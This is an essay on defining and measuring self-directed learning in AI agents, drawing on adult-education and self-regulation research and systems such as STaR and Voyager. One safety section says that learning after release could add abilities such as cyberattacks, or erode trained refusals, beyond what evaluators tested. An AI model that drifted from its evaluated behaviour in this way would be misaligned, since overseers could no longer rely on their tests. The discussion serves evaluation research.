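# Measuring when an AI agent becomes capable of self-directed learning

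## What self-directed learning is, in people and in AI agents

In self-directed learning, the learner chooses what to learn and where to learn it from, as well as doing the studying. Adult educators developed the idea to describe people who learn outside classrooms, and people have recently begun to ask whether AI agents can do it too. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, together with the software that runs it.

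Suppose a company gives an agent a computer, a few hundred dollars to spend and no syllabus. A week later the disk holds forty pages of notes on an obscure file format, a dozen scripts, and a set of practice problems whose answers the agent has marked mostly correct. These files alone don't show whether the agent taught itself anything. The model may already have known the format. The software around the model may instruct it to pick a technical subject and take notes, in which case a programmer made the most important choice. Only the agent has checked the answers to the practice problems.

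Some real systems come close to this case. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that explores without any request from a user. It keeps an index of its own skills and consults it when deciding what to try next, and the language model scores utility and innovation from 1 to 10. But a timer starts the exploration every six minutes, with a fixed prompt that points the agent to a written procedure. The prototype in *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) started with a description of a simulated world, a few programming interfaces and no goals. It came up with its own goals and wrote code to pursue them, though it became less robust as the world grew more complex. Whether either system directs its own learning depends on the definition of self-directed learning, which educators have debated for half a century.

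### Knowles's definition

Most people still start from the definition that Malcolm Knowles, an American adult educator, gave in 1975, which Stephen Brookfield quotes in full in *Self-directed learning*. Knowles's learner takes the initiative in diagnosing what they need to learn, setting goals, identifying people and materials to learn from, choosing and carrying out strategies, and evaluating the outcome. The learner does this "with or without the help of others", and Knowles expected that teachers, mentors or peers would usually help. So a learner who asks an expert a question is still self-directed, though it would count against them if the expert decided what they study.

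For Brookfield, self-direction means that the learner controls all the decisions about learning and has access to a full range of resources. He warns that learning can look self-directed when learners set their own pace, pick their materials and apply their own criteria, but someone else has already fixed the range of acceptable content. Brookfield was thinking of political conformity, but the description also fits an agent whose software offers it a menu of twelve topics.

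Self-regulated learning is a narrower idea than self-directed learning. Self-regulated learners plan, monitor and adjust their own study, but a teacher or anyone else may have set the goal. Loyens, Magda and Rikers (2008), in *Self-directed learning in problem-based learning and its relationships with self-regulated learning*, say that self-directed learning can include self-regulated learning, but not the reverse. *Enabling Self-Directed Academic and Personal Wellbeing Through Cognitive Education* distinguishes the two by who defines the task. Self-directed learners always define it themselves, while self-regulated learning ranges from heavy teacher control to learning determined mostly by the student's own choices.

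Researchers often use "self-directed learning" and "self-regulated learning" interchangeably, as Tan (2024) points out in *Self-Directed and Self-Regulated Learning in Professional Development (SDRL-PD)*. Research on self-direction grew out of adult education and covers the whole course of a person's learning, while research on self-regulation grew out of cognitive psychology and covers particular tasks, mostly in schools and universities. Tan adds that experimenters who study self-regulation usually assign the task, so their work covers little about how people come to start learning something. Nearly all the detailed theories of how study works come from this research, and they mostly begin after someone has picked the subject. An agent that studies an assigned topic very well has therefore shown self-regulation, but not necessarily self-direction.

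### How a learner regulates study

In *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner*, the educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman (2002) describes Tracy, a high-school student with a mathematics exam in two weeks. Her only goal is to do as well as she can. She doesn't plan her time, ends up cramming for a few hours, and can't tell how well prepared she is. When the exam goes badly, she blames a lack of mathematical ability. She won't ask for help because she is afraid of looking stupid.

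Zimmerman's model has three phases, illustrated here by an imagined student, Tracy. In *forethought*, before studying, she analyses the task, sets a specific goal (say, nine out of ten fraction problems right, without notes, by Thursday) and picks a method. In *performance*, she uses the method and monitors herself as she works. She might note how long each problem takes, or study one evening with music and one without to see whether music makes her work worse. In *self-reflection*, she compares the result with her goal and looks for a cause. Suppose she gets six right. Blaming fixed ability would leave her nothing to change and little reason to go on, but if she sees that she keeps inverting the wrong fraction, she has something to fix. The model is a cycle because each reflection informs the next round of forethought.

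Some experimental evidence supports the cycle. Panadero (2017), in *A Review of Self-regulated Learning*, reports a study of basketball free throws with 50 college students. Some learned to carry out one phase of the cycle, some two and some all three, while one comparison group only practised and another did not practise at all. Scores rose with the number of phases taught. The study was small and tested a physical skill, so it would be useful to repeat it with algebra. Much of Zimmerman's model concerns motivation (belief in one's own ability, interest, satisfaction), which has no settled counterpart in a language model. But an observer can look for planning, self-observation and changes of method in an agent's behaviour.

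Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin give a finer-grained account of the moment when Tracy looks at her six correct answers. Their model also has phases: defining the task, setting goals and planning, carrying out the study, and making larger changes for the future. What drives it is a comparison that can occur in any of them. Winne, in *Learning Analytics for Self-Regulated Learning*, breaks each event down into five parts, with the acronym COPES:

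- *Conditions*: whatever bears on the work, such as the time available and what the learner already knows.
- *Operations*: what the learner does with the information, such as searching, rehearsing or paraphrasing.
- *Products*: what the operations create, here ten worked problems.
- *Evaluations*: judgements of how well a product fits the standards.
- *Standards*: the criteria for a good product, here nine right without notes.

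The goal for a product is its set of standards, which is why the original Tracy can't gauge her preparation. Any result meets the standard "as well as I can", so comparing her work with it never gives her a reason to do anything differently. *What the submission does not show* (Kontorovich and Wallach, 2026) likewise summarises the model as one in which any control the learner exercises comes from comparing a product with a standard.

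According to Winne, a learner with no learning objectives may look for good examples to compare their work with, and one can infer from the search that they are trying to build a standard. An agent with no syllabus starts in this position, and has to find out what competence in a subject looks like before it can tell whether it has any. Winne also holds that self-regulation becomes observable only when the learner adjusts something, so an observer needs records made over time, which researchers call trace data. Finished work can hide the whole process. Kontorovich and Wallach followed 23 linear algebra students who did homework with language models, and most of the solutions they handed in stayed close to the model's output, even where the chat logs showed that the student had offered conjectures and checked ideas along the way. Similarly, the forty pages of notes on the agent's disk may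 not show how the agent produced them.

To compare a product with a standard, a learner needs information about their own state. Most researchers study this using a framework from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, whose *Metamemory* (1990) divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work. For a student preparing for an exam, *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) notes, this includes reading, relating the material to what they remember, filling gaps by inference and trying to memorise. The meta level holds a model of how that work is going. In *monitoring*, the meta level receives information from the object level, and in *control*, it starts, continues or stops some activity there. Nelson and Narens compare these to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Control yields no information of its own, so a system without monitoring couldn't tell whether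 its commands had worked.

The framework gives a simple rule for when to stop studying. The learner first sets a *norm of study*, the degree of mastery they think the test will need, raised somewhat to allow for forgetting. During study they make a *judgement of learning*, a prediction of how well they will do later. If *J* is the judgement for an item and *N* is the norm, study continues until *J* ≥ *N*. The rule works well only if *J* is accurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right. The students then recalled 49%, which shows how wrong learners can be about having studied enough. The rule may not always fail this way, since each item got only one study session and people do manage to learn things thoroughly over several.

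Nelson and Narens suspected that a student who judges an item straight after reading it can misjudge how well they have learned it, because they may be consulting short-term memory when the exam will depend on long-term memory. In Nelson and Narens's preliminary results, judgements made after a short delay predicted later recall better. An agent can make much the same error if it tests itself while it can still see the page it has just read.

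### Where an agent's learning is kept

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to select and carry out actions towards a goal. Ordinary program code manages those actions, tracks the state of the work and connects the model to tools. Engineers often call this surrounding software the *harness*. It includes the standing instructions, the memory system and the loop that calls the model again after each step. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, and a decision that looks like the model's may have come from the harness.

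*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives the probability that an agent produces an output *X* as *P*(*X* | *θ*, *C*). *θ* is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with any other durable product of training. *C* is the context, the text available to the model at that moment, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the agent has opened. To change what the agent does, learning has to change *θ* or *C*.

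Changing *C* is the quick way. When an agent reads a manual, the text enters its context, and the agent can then answer questions about it. That context is gone when the session ends. The agent may lose it sooner in a long session, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the harness may drop or condense the older part.

Stored notes and skills carry learning from one session to the next. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs programs. After feedback on its repairs, the agent revises a written skill, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, saves it, and retrieves it for similar tasks. Skills can also include executable files, and *SimSkill* (2026) describes the common practice of packaging these with instructions and reference material in a folder that an agent can search. None of this alters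 the model. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) observes that when the weights stay fixed, past experience can affect a decision only through the supplied context. A saved note lasts as long as its file, but it has an effect only when the harness or the agent brings it back into *C*. It can also be retrieved at the wrong time. For example, a repair rule learned from one type of bug may appear in the prompt for another.

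Changing the weights is slower, but its effects last longest. What a model learns in training affects every later output, without the agent having to look up a file, until further training overwrites it. The developers of most self-improving agents in the recent literature instead freeze the weights and let notes accumulate. An agent with a budget could in principle pay to train a model with public weights, but this wouldn't change the model directing its work unless the harness then swapped in the newly trained one.

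Researchers disagree about whether accumulating notes counts as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning through its memory while the base model stays unchanged. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* replies, in effect, that the model reading the notes is the same frozen model every session, and that the ability disappears when the notes do. The two papers hardly differ on the facts. If the learner is the agent, including its harness, then the agent has learned the skills in its store even though the model hasn't. That seems the right way to count for anyone testing an agent, provided they say whether they mean the agent or the model. Unlike human learning, notes can also be copied directly from one learner to another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites two projects in which skills developed with one model remained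 useful to others, so an agent can copy a folder and acquire what another agent took a week to work out.

### Why the question matters for safety

Developers test an AI system before they release it, and then they and everyone else rely on the results. This works if the system stays roughly the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* describes a system's abilities and tendencies as a profile that changes after release, both within each session and from one session to the next. A test of the system as released measures the profile's starting point. An analysis in Lawfare warns that a model that continues to train during use could gain a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or regain a tendency that its developer had removed.

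Safety training is vulnerable in the same way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its abilities, so training that adds new abilities may weaken the refusals. This argument is based on how neural networks learn, and it applies only where the weights change. For an agent with a frozen model, the concern is that its store of skills grows while the trained refusals stay the same, so the agent in use is no longer the one that evaluators saw with an empty store.

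People disagree about how much a frozen model can gain from its own notes. One can argue that the gain must be modest, because the same model has to understand and combine whatever the notes contain. But a skill can include working code, so an agent can immediately reuse a program that took it three days to get right. The question can't be settled by definition, so the gain has to be measured for each agent.

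Self-direction also makes an agent's learning harder to evaluate. If a company retrains a model on its customers' support tickets, evaluators know what to test for, but they can't know in advance what an agent will study if it picks its own subjects. They could find out afterwards by reading its records, if the records are complete, but a test designed before release has to cover abilities that nobody has yet chosen. It is therefore useful to know whether an agent can choose a goal, find sources and check its understanding without a person making those decisions, and whether it tends to do so when nobody asks.

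## Defining what would count as self-directed

It is hard to test whether an agent directs its own learning while the question stays that broad. It becomes easier if the tester breaks a stretch of study into decisions and finds out who made each one. The agent that filled a disk with notes on a file format went through at least five:

- *What to learn*: this file format, and not another one, or Portuguese.
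- *From what*: the official specification, a forum, or a pile of sample files.
- *How*: by taking notes, writing a program that reads the format, or working through problems.
- *When to stop*: after forty pages, or when the money ran out.
- *Whether it worked*: by marking its own answers, or by opening a file it had never seen.

The model, a person or the harness may have made a given decision, and the tester can often find out which by reading the instructions and records. If the standing instructions contain the words "pick a file format", a programmer chose the subject. If the records show the model listing six subjects and giving reasons for one of them, the model probably chose it. An agent can also revisit a decision several times in a week, for instance when it gives up on the forum and turns to the sample files, so the tester has to read the whole record.

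### Intrinsic and extrinsic control

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, divide up learning in a similar way. They argue that agents won't keep improving across many subjects unless they take over managing their own learning. As in Nelson and Narens's framework, a higher level monitors and controls a lower one, which here is the learning itself. The higher level has three components. *Metacognitive knowledge* is what the agent knows about its own abilities, the demands of a task and the merits of different ways to learn. *Metacognitive planning* is choosing what to learn and how. *Metacognitive evaluation* is tracking progress and judging afterwards whether the plan was good. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows that her endurance is better than her agility, plans drills accordingly, counts her successful passes, and notices when practising alone has stopped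 helping and she needs a coach.

Planning covers the first three decisions on the list, and evaluation covers the last two. Mistakes in the agent's knowledge can lead it to make any of the five badly. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it knows the file format won't choose to study it.

Liu and van der Schaar also distinguish two kinds of reflection that are easy to confuse in an agent's logs. An agent may examine why its program failed on a sample file and then fix the program. It may also assess whether writing programs is teaching it more than reading the specification would. Only the second is reflection on learning. In 2025 they found few agents, if any, that revised how they learned, and most applied one fixed method to everything.

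Their definition of metacognitive learning doesn't specify who manages the learning. They call it *intrinsic* when the agent does and *extrinsic* when a mechanism designed by people does. They argue that extrinsic control breaks down in two situations. The agent may move to a subject where the mechanism no longer works, as when a loop that relies on an answer key is applied to a subject without one. Or the agent may outgrow the mechanism, for example by becoming better at producing solutions than at checking them, so that it gains less and less from marking its own work. This is an argument for building agents with intrinsic control, but it also means that a tester can look for the difference in subjects the designers didn't have in mind.

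### STaR and Voyager

Two of their cases show how far a name or a headline can mislead. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built what they called a "Self-Taught Reasoner". They started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, a few worked examples (typically ten), and a large set of problems with answers but no working. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The model attempts every problem, writing out its reasoning and then an answer.
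2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that reaches it. The hint doesn't appear in the resulting training example, which looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on everything it has kept, and the cycle starts again with the new model. The researchers continue until performance levels off.

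The model learned a great deal this way. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger that had trained directly on the answers. After sixteen rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, having started below 1% on two-digit sums. But it made none of the five decisions. People chose the problems and supplied the answers, a fixed loop determined the method, the researchers decided when to stop, and the answer key determined what counted as success. The key covers only final answers, so the program also keeps bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Liu and van der Schaar describe STaR's control as largely extrinsic.

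*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a harder case. It connects GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game with no set ending in which players gather materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 proposes the next task after seeing the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures. It then writes a program to carry out the task. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is done and suggests corrections if it isn't. Programs that pass go into a library of skills that later programs can reuse.

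Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. They then removed parts of the system one at a time. The number of items fell by 93% when random task order replaced GPT-4's choices, and by 73% without the critic, which checked the results. A sequence of tasks they designed by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. So choosing the task and checking the result both mattered a great deal, and GPT-4 was doing both.

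Liu and van der Schaar conclude that Voyager's metacognitive knowledge and planning are internal to the agent, while its way of acquiring skills is fixed. The full prompts, which Wang and colleagues print, suggest the agent has slightly less freedom than this. The researchers set the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, required tasks to be novel but not too hard, and ruled out building, planting and trading because the critic couldn't see the screen. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources from wood up to diamond. A warm-up schedule withholds information about the agent's health and hunger from GPT-4 until the agent has completed fifteen tasks. After four failed attempts at a task, the program moves on to another.

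GPT-4 was therefore choosing the next step in a sequence that people had partly planned, much like Brookfield's learner, who picks freely from a range that someone else has fixed. Some of its mistakes show that it still made the choices itself. For example, it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game and which nobody had listed.

### The objection that someone programmed every agent

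Liu and van der Schaar argue in a footnote that although people start every agent off, what matters is who makes the decisions during learning. They are answering the objection that an agent's planning is never really its own if a person wrote the instructions telling it to plan. Their answer seems right about the agent's history. A student who picked up the habit of planning from a teacher still makes her own plans.

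It works less well as a rule for sorting decisions, because it depends on what counts as part of the agent. Earlier in the same paper, Liu and van der Schaar attribute an agent's behaviour to its model's weights and its source code, and they count the standing instructions as source code. If the code is part of the agent, so is Voyager's limit of four attempts, and hardly anything in Voyager is extrinsic. They clearly don't intend this, since they call human-designed loops extrinsic, but a tester needs a narrower rule.

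A workable definition is that a decision belongs to the agent if the model's output determines it and the instructions allowed other choices. This definition is compatible with counting the harness as part of the learner. In Voyager, the agent learned the skills in its library, but a programmer set the four-attempt limit before the agent started. If an agent rewrites its own harness and raises the limit to ten, the new limit is the agent's decision.

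The tester can check whether a decision is the agent's or its programmers' by changing the agent's situation and seeing whether the decision changes. Voyager should propose different tasks when its inventory is empty than when it is full of iron, but its limit of four attempts per task stays the same. The tester also has to read the code, because a decision can change with the situation and still follow a rule that a programmer chose, such as always selecting the skill with the lowest recent score.

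Training makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a developer deletes the instruction "choose a technical subject and take notes" and trains the model until it does this anyway. The subject now comes from the model's output and nothing in the prompt restricts it, so the agent would pass, even though its behaviour is the same as before. An evaluator could accept this result, since human curiosity has causes too, but it is more useful to test the agent where a technical subject would be a poor choice. For example, the agent could be given a month of customer letters in Portuguese to answer and left to decide what to study. An agent with only the trained habit will probably still choose something technical, such as another file format.

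### A ladder of help levels

People and agents usually share these decisions. Liu and van der Schaar describe several arrangements, including one where people set the broad objectives and the agent manages the rest, and another where people hand over more as the agent proves itself. A test needs to control how the decisions are shared. The *help level* is the number of the five decisions, from zero to five, that people or the harness make for the agent. It counts only decisions, so an agent at level 0 may still ask an expert questions, as Knowles's learners do.

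| Help level | People or the harness decide | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Goal, sources, method, stopping point, check | Nothing |
| 4 | Goal, sources, stopping point, check | Method |
| 3 | Goal, sources, check | Method, stopping point |
| 2 | Goal, sources | Method, stopping point, check |
| 1 | Goal | Sources, method, stopping point, check |
| 0 | Nothing | All five |

Either the agent or someone else can make each of the five decisions, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the table uses six of them. The agent takes over the choice of sources and goal last because these two decisions separate self-directed from self-regulated learning. Learning well at level 2, where others still make both decisions, therefore shows self-regulation, and only level 0 fully tests self-direction.

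Evaluators can test the same agent at all six levels on comparable subjects, and a drop between two neighbouring levels points to the decision it handles badly. If an agent masters a file format at level 2 but learns almost nothing at level 1, it probably can't find good sources. Evaluators can also use the levels to set a threshold, which comes later.

Existing systems don't follow the order of the table. Besides STaR and Voyager, Liu and van der Schaar discuss Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023 in which language models play the inhabitants. The characters plan their days, visit cafés and talk to each other. Now and then a reflection step runs, in which a character might notice a new interest in academic research, and the conclusion goes into its memory and affects its later plans. The three systems divide the decisions roughly like this:

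| | What to learn | From what | How | When to stop | Whether it worked | Help level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | People | Fixed loop | People | Answer key | 5 |
| Voyager | GPT-4, within a set goal | People | Fixed loop | Fixed rule | GPT-4 | 3 |
| Generative Agents | Model | Model | Fixed loop | Nobody | Nobody | 3 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Voyager learns mainly from the game itself, and although a model writes questions to look up in a Minecraft wiki, the researchers chose the wiki. A strict tester might say that the overall goal already determines what Voyager learns, and put it at level 4. It is therefore better to report the whole row than the level alone.

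Liu and van der Schaar place Generative Agents above Voyager because its characters reflect on their experience in ways that change their later behaviour. On the ladder, the two are at the same level, because nobody in Generative Agents decides when a character has learned enough or checks whether it has learned anything. A decision that nobody makes should count as prescribed, because the designers settled it by leaving it out. Otherwise, an agent could get closer to level 0 by never checking its work.

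Liu and van der Schaar tentatively suggest from these cases that agents with more intrinsic control make more sustained progress, and they call for systematic studies. The three systems do such different things that comparing them is weak evidence for this. The comparison within Voyager is better evidence because only the source of the tasks changed, but it covers only one game, which GPT-4 had already learned a lot about.

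### Comparison with Zimmerman's four levels

Educational psychologists have a ladder of their own. Besides his three-phase cycle of study, Zimmerman described four levels through which a learner takes over a skill from other people. Kitsantas, Bembenutty and colleagues (2025), in *Barry J. Zimmerman's Enduring Legacy*, summarise it as a path from external guidance to internal control. Schunk (1999), in *Social-Self Interaction and Achievement Behavior*, explains what happens at each level:

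- *Observation*: the learner watches someone demonstrate the skill and picks up its main features, but can't necessarily perform it.
- *Emulation*: the learner can perform the general pattern, with outside help such as a further demonstration.
- *Self-control*: the learner uses the skill independently on related tasks, still following the demonstrator's version.
- *Self-regulation*: the learner adapts the skill as conditions change, decides when to use it, and keeps going because of personal goals.

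Like the help levels, these stages describe control passing to the learner. A tester can use the distinction between the last two, self-control and self-regulation. An agent that repeats a study routine from its instructions has reached something like self-control, and if it changes the routine when the material changes, that looks more like self-regulation.

But Zimmerman's levels describe how well someone has mastered a particular skill, while help levels describe the conditions of a test. A person can be at Zimmerman's fourth level in tennis and the first in the cello. A tester can change the help level from 5 to 0 between two tests of the same agent, even if the agent hasn't developed at all. Zimmerman's learner also begins with a skill that somebody is demonstrating, so the model covers little of how people choose which skill to learn. A learner could reach its highest level while a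 teacher still chose the subject and the books, which would be help level 2.

Independence also means something different in each. Advanced learners still use coaches and tutors to refine what they do, and Schunk warns that "self-regulation does not mean social independence". A tester who took the fourth level to mean working alone would penalise an agent for asking a sensible question.

People also don't always move through the levels in order. Schunk says that the levels don't form a stage model, and that someone may learn an instrument by ear without a teacher. In one experiment on dart-throwing, sixth-graders who practised emulation and then self-control improved more than those who skipped either, but fifth-graders did equally well with only one of the two. We have even less reason to expect a language model to follow the order, because it has been trained on descriptions of a vast number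 of skills and may perform some of them without being taught.

### Testing the model or the whole system

A tester still has to decide whether to rate the model alone or the whole system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues for evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how a system works inside, its parts may be hard to separate, and results for a bare model won't represent the product people use. The paper adds that the human brain has modules too.

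They also admit two drawbacks. First, the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. Second, tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

The calculator problem is worse for self-direction, because the harness may contain the decisions being tested. A system with an excellent built-in curriculum could learn more than any rival even if its model chose nothing. Testing the bare model would avoid this, but a bare model can't keep notes between sessions, so it would fail whether or not it could direct its own learning. The best solution is probably to test the whole system and count every decision in its harness towards the help level. If a company won't show testers the harness,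 they can still measure how much the system learned, but they can't say at what help level.

Swapping an agent's parts can also show what each contributes, and Wang and colleagues did some of this with Voyager. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did, with the rest of the system unchanged. They also set four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts. Without its skill library, it succeeded in eleven but needed more rounds. AutoGPT, another harness run with GPT-4, succeeded in none on its own and in four with Voyager's library. The model, the harness and the stored skills all contributed, which a single score for Voyager would not have shown.

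Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each. One faculty is learning, the ability to acquire knowledge and skills. Another is metacognition, which includes judging how well one has learned something and choosing a learning strategy. A third, executive functions, includes setting goals. Self-directed learning needs all three, but a system could do well on each separately without using its judgement of what it has learned to decide what to study next. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of single faculties can't replace tests of complete tasks. The complete task for self-direction is a whole episode of learning, and the narrower tests help explain why an agent failed it.

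### Testing capability or propensity

Burnell and colleagues also briefly distinguish a system's *propensities*, or what it tends to do, from what it can do. They expect propensities to affect how safe and reliable the system is in use. An agent might be able to direct its own learning but never do so unless someone asks.

To test the capability, a tester can give the agent a week and some money and ask it to choose something worth learning and learn it. But this request already settles whether to study at all, which isn't one of the five decisions. A test of propensity has to leave that choice to the agent. The tester might give it an ordinary job, such as converting files in a format it handles badly, with time to spare and no mention of learning, and watch whether it stops to study the format. Propensity is a rate, so the test needs many runs; a single run can't reliably distinguish an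 agent that studies in three runs out of a hundred from one that studies in ninety. The rate may also depend on the standing instructions, and an agent told to finish as fast as possible may never study.

The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. An agent that studies unasked and learns something has shown that it can, but if an agent doesn't study, we can't tell whether it could, just as we can't tell whether someone who never cooks is able to.

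Evaluators testing capability normally look for the prompt that brings out a system's best performance, since a poor prompt can make an able system look weak. In a test of self-directed learning, however, a better prompt may take over a decision the agent is supposed to make. For example, "Choose a subject in which you often make mistakes" supplies the criterion for choosing a goal, even though it sounds like encouragement. A reasonable compromise is a prompt that explains the tools and tells the agent to keep going, but does not narrow the subject, sources, method, stopping point or check. The tester should publish the exact wording so that others can judge how much guidance the agent received.

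The capability test has to come first when the goal is to find out when an agent becomes able to direct its own learning. A developer about to release the agent should also measure how often it does so unprompted, because this affects how soon the deployed agent will differ from the one evaluators examined. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, since any user can ask the agent to do it in one sentence.

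## Choosing instruments from research on human learners

A tester has to observe the agent at work to find out who made each decision in a week of study. Educational psychologists have had the same problem with students since the 1980s. They have tried questionnaires, interviews, asking students to think aloud, and software that logs every click, and have compared these instruments with fairly discouraging results. Some of the trouble comes from human memory and the work of watching people, which matter much less with agents. But agents have read a great deal about how good students study, which creates a new problem.

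### Aptitude and event

In 2000 Philip Winne and Nancy Perry distinguished between studying self-regulation as an *aptitude* and as an *event*. Kontorovich and Wallach describe an aptitude as an attribute that should be fairly stable across occasions, and an event as regulation within a stretch of activity that has something before and after it. For example, "Tracy usually plans her revision" describes an aptitude, while "On Tuesday Tracy got six problems out of ten right and switched from rereading to practice" describes an event.

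The popular questionnaires measure aptitude. McCardle and Hadwin (2015), in *Using multiple, contextualized data sources to measure learners' perceptions of their self-regulated learning*, object that these questionnaires make students average over reading, revising for exams and writing essays, which hides small adjustments. The way people study changes with the task. Ten of the 15 linear algebra students who completed all three of Kontorovich and Wallach's homework tasks changed the main way they used the language model between tasks, for example from having it solve the problem to having it check their work.

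The ability to direct one's own learning is an aptitude, but the good evidence for it comes from events, meaning what an agent does in individual runs. A tester therefore needs many runs on different subjects before drawing a general conclusion. That conclusion applies only to the combination of model and harness tested, and it may not hold for a new version of either.

Researchers who study human learners divide their instruments into *on-line* and *off-line* measures. On-line measures, which need not involve the internet, record learners while they study. Off-line measures, such as questionnaires, are taken before or after a study session.

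### Questionnaires

Three questionnaires come up constantly in this research:

- The *Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire* has 81 statements about motivation and study strategies. Students rate each from 1 ("not at all true of me") to 7 ("very true of me"), and the researcher averages the ratings on each scale.
- The *Metacognitive Awareness Inventory* has 52 statements. Some concern what people know about their own learning, and others how they regulate it, for example by planning or by checking their progress.
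- Lucy Guglielmino's *Self-Directed Learning Readiness Scale*, from 1977, has 58 statements about attitudes such as initiative, love of learning and willingness to take responsibility for it. The ratings add up to one total. It is the closest of the three to self-direction, though someone can be ready to direct their own learning and never do it.

People answer these questionnaires consistently. *Evaluating metacognitive self-reports* (Craig, Hale and colleagues, 2020) lists Cronbach's alphas of 0.95 and 0.93 for the two original samples of the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory. Alpha is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, but it doesn't measure whether their answers are true.

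It is less clear what the inventory measures. Its designers intended it to measure eight components, but later analyses found four, five, six or eight. In one sample of 622 university students, none of the four structures the researchers tried fitted well, and a two-factor structure fitted well only after they dropped 33 of the 52 statements. Craig and colleagues conclude that self-reports can separate knowledge about learning from regulation of learning, but can't reliably separate skills within each. This is a serious limitation for a tester who wants to know whether an agent plans well but monitors badly.

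The more important question is whether people do what they report. Craig and colleagues pooled 23 correlations between off-line and on-line measures and got *r* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.31). *Multimethod assessment of self-regulated learning in primary, secondary, and tertiary education* (Ruhl, Perels and Dörrenbächer-Ulrich, 2025) pooled a partly different set of studies and got 0.15 (0.03 to 0.26). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two kinds of measure have in common, about 5% and 2%. Questionnaires about a task the student has just finished do somewhat better than general ones. In a review cited by Craig and colleagues, correlations with think-aloud protocols ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 for task-specific questionnaires and from −0.07 to 0.22 for general ones.

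*Measuring metacognitive skills for mathematics* (Veenman and van Cleef, 2019) compared five instruments on the same 30 secondary-school students. The students filled in two general questionnaires before a mathematics task, thought aloud and were observed during it, and answered a questionnaire about it afterwards. The two general questionnaires were poor at predicting performance and agreed poorly with the other measures. The questionnaire given afterwards did slightly better, and the two on-line methods, thinking aloud and observation, did best. The sample is small, but the result agrees with earlier studies of reading.

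McCardle and Hadwin describe a study in which students reported using study tactics more often than computer records showed. Students may forget what they did, or remember only a few unrepresentative evenings. They may also report the strategies they believe are effective, whether or not they use them.

Questionnaires do somewhat better on motivation. Ruhl and colleagues found a pooled correlation with achievement of 0.28 for motivation scores, against 0.18 for metacognition and 0.07 for cognitive strategies such as memorising. This makes sense, because motivation consists partly of beliefs, which people can report. Unfortunately, motivation is also the part of self-regulated learning with no settled counterpart in a language model.

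McCardle and Hadwin still defend self-report. They argue that learners act on their judgements even when these are wrong, so a researcher who wants to explain what a student did needs to know what the student believed. For example, Tracy may stop revising on Wednesday because she wrongly thinks she understands fractions. In their study, 263 university students answered a questionnaire about one recent study session and also wrote weekly reflections, which avoids some of the averaging across sessions.

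The case against general questionnaires is much stronger for an AI agent. These instruments have been in print for decades, along with thousands of pages of advice on how to study, so a model's training data almost certainly shows which answers describe a good learner. An agent with a frozen model also can't remember what it usually does. At the start of a session, its only record of its past is its stored notes. If the notes are empty, a claim that it regularly checks its progress must come from its training or its instructions.

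A tester can check whether a questionnaire measures how an agent studies by giving it again to the same model without any tools, notes or opportunity to study. If the scores are the same, they can't depend on how the agent studies. A high Cronbach's alpha wouldn't show otherwise, since a model playing a diligent student will answer consistently. A hundred runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a hundred respondents.

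The *strategy knowledge test* is a less common off-line instrument. The researcher describes a situation, learners rate how useful various strategies would be in it, and the score is their agreement with experts. Ruhl and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.16 between people's scores on the metacognitive part and their achievement. A capable model will probably do very well on such a test, but the test can help explain a failure. If an agent rates self-testing far above rereading and then spends a week rereading, it has the knowledge but isn't using it.

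### Interviews and microanalysis

In a structured interview, the researcher describes a situation, such as a mathematics test next week, asks what the student would do, and sorts the answers into categories of strategy. Answering is harder than agreeing with a printed statement, because the student has to think of the strategies, but the method still depends on memory and honest reporting. In Craig and colleagues' analysis, one extreme result, a correlation of 0.93 between an interview and a questionnaire, made interviews seem to produce stronger correlations than other measures of metacognitive knowledge. An interview is hardly better than a questionnaire for an agent, since a language model can list good strategies as easily as it can recognise them.

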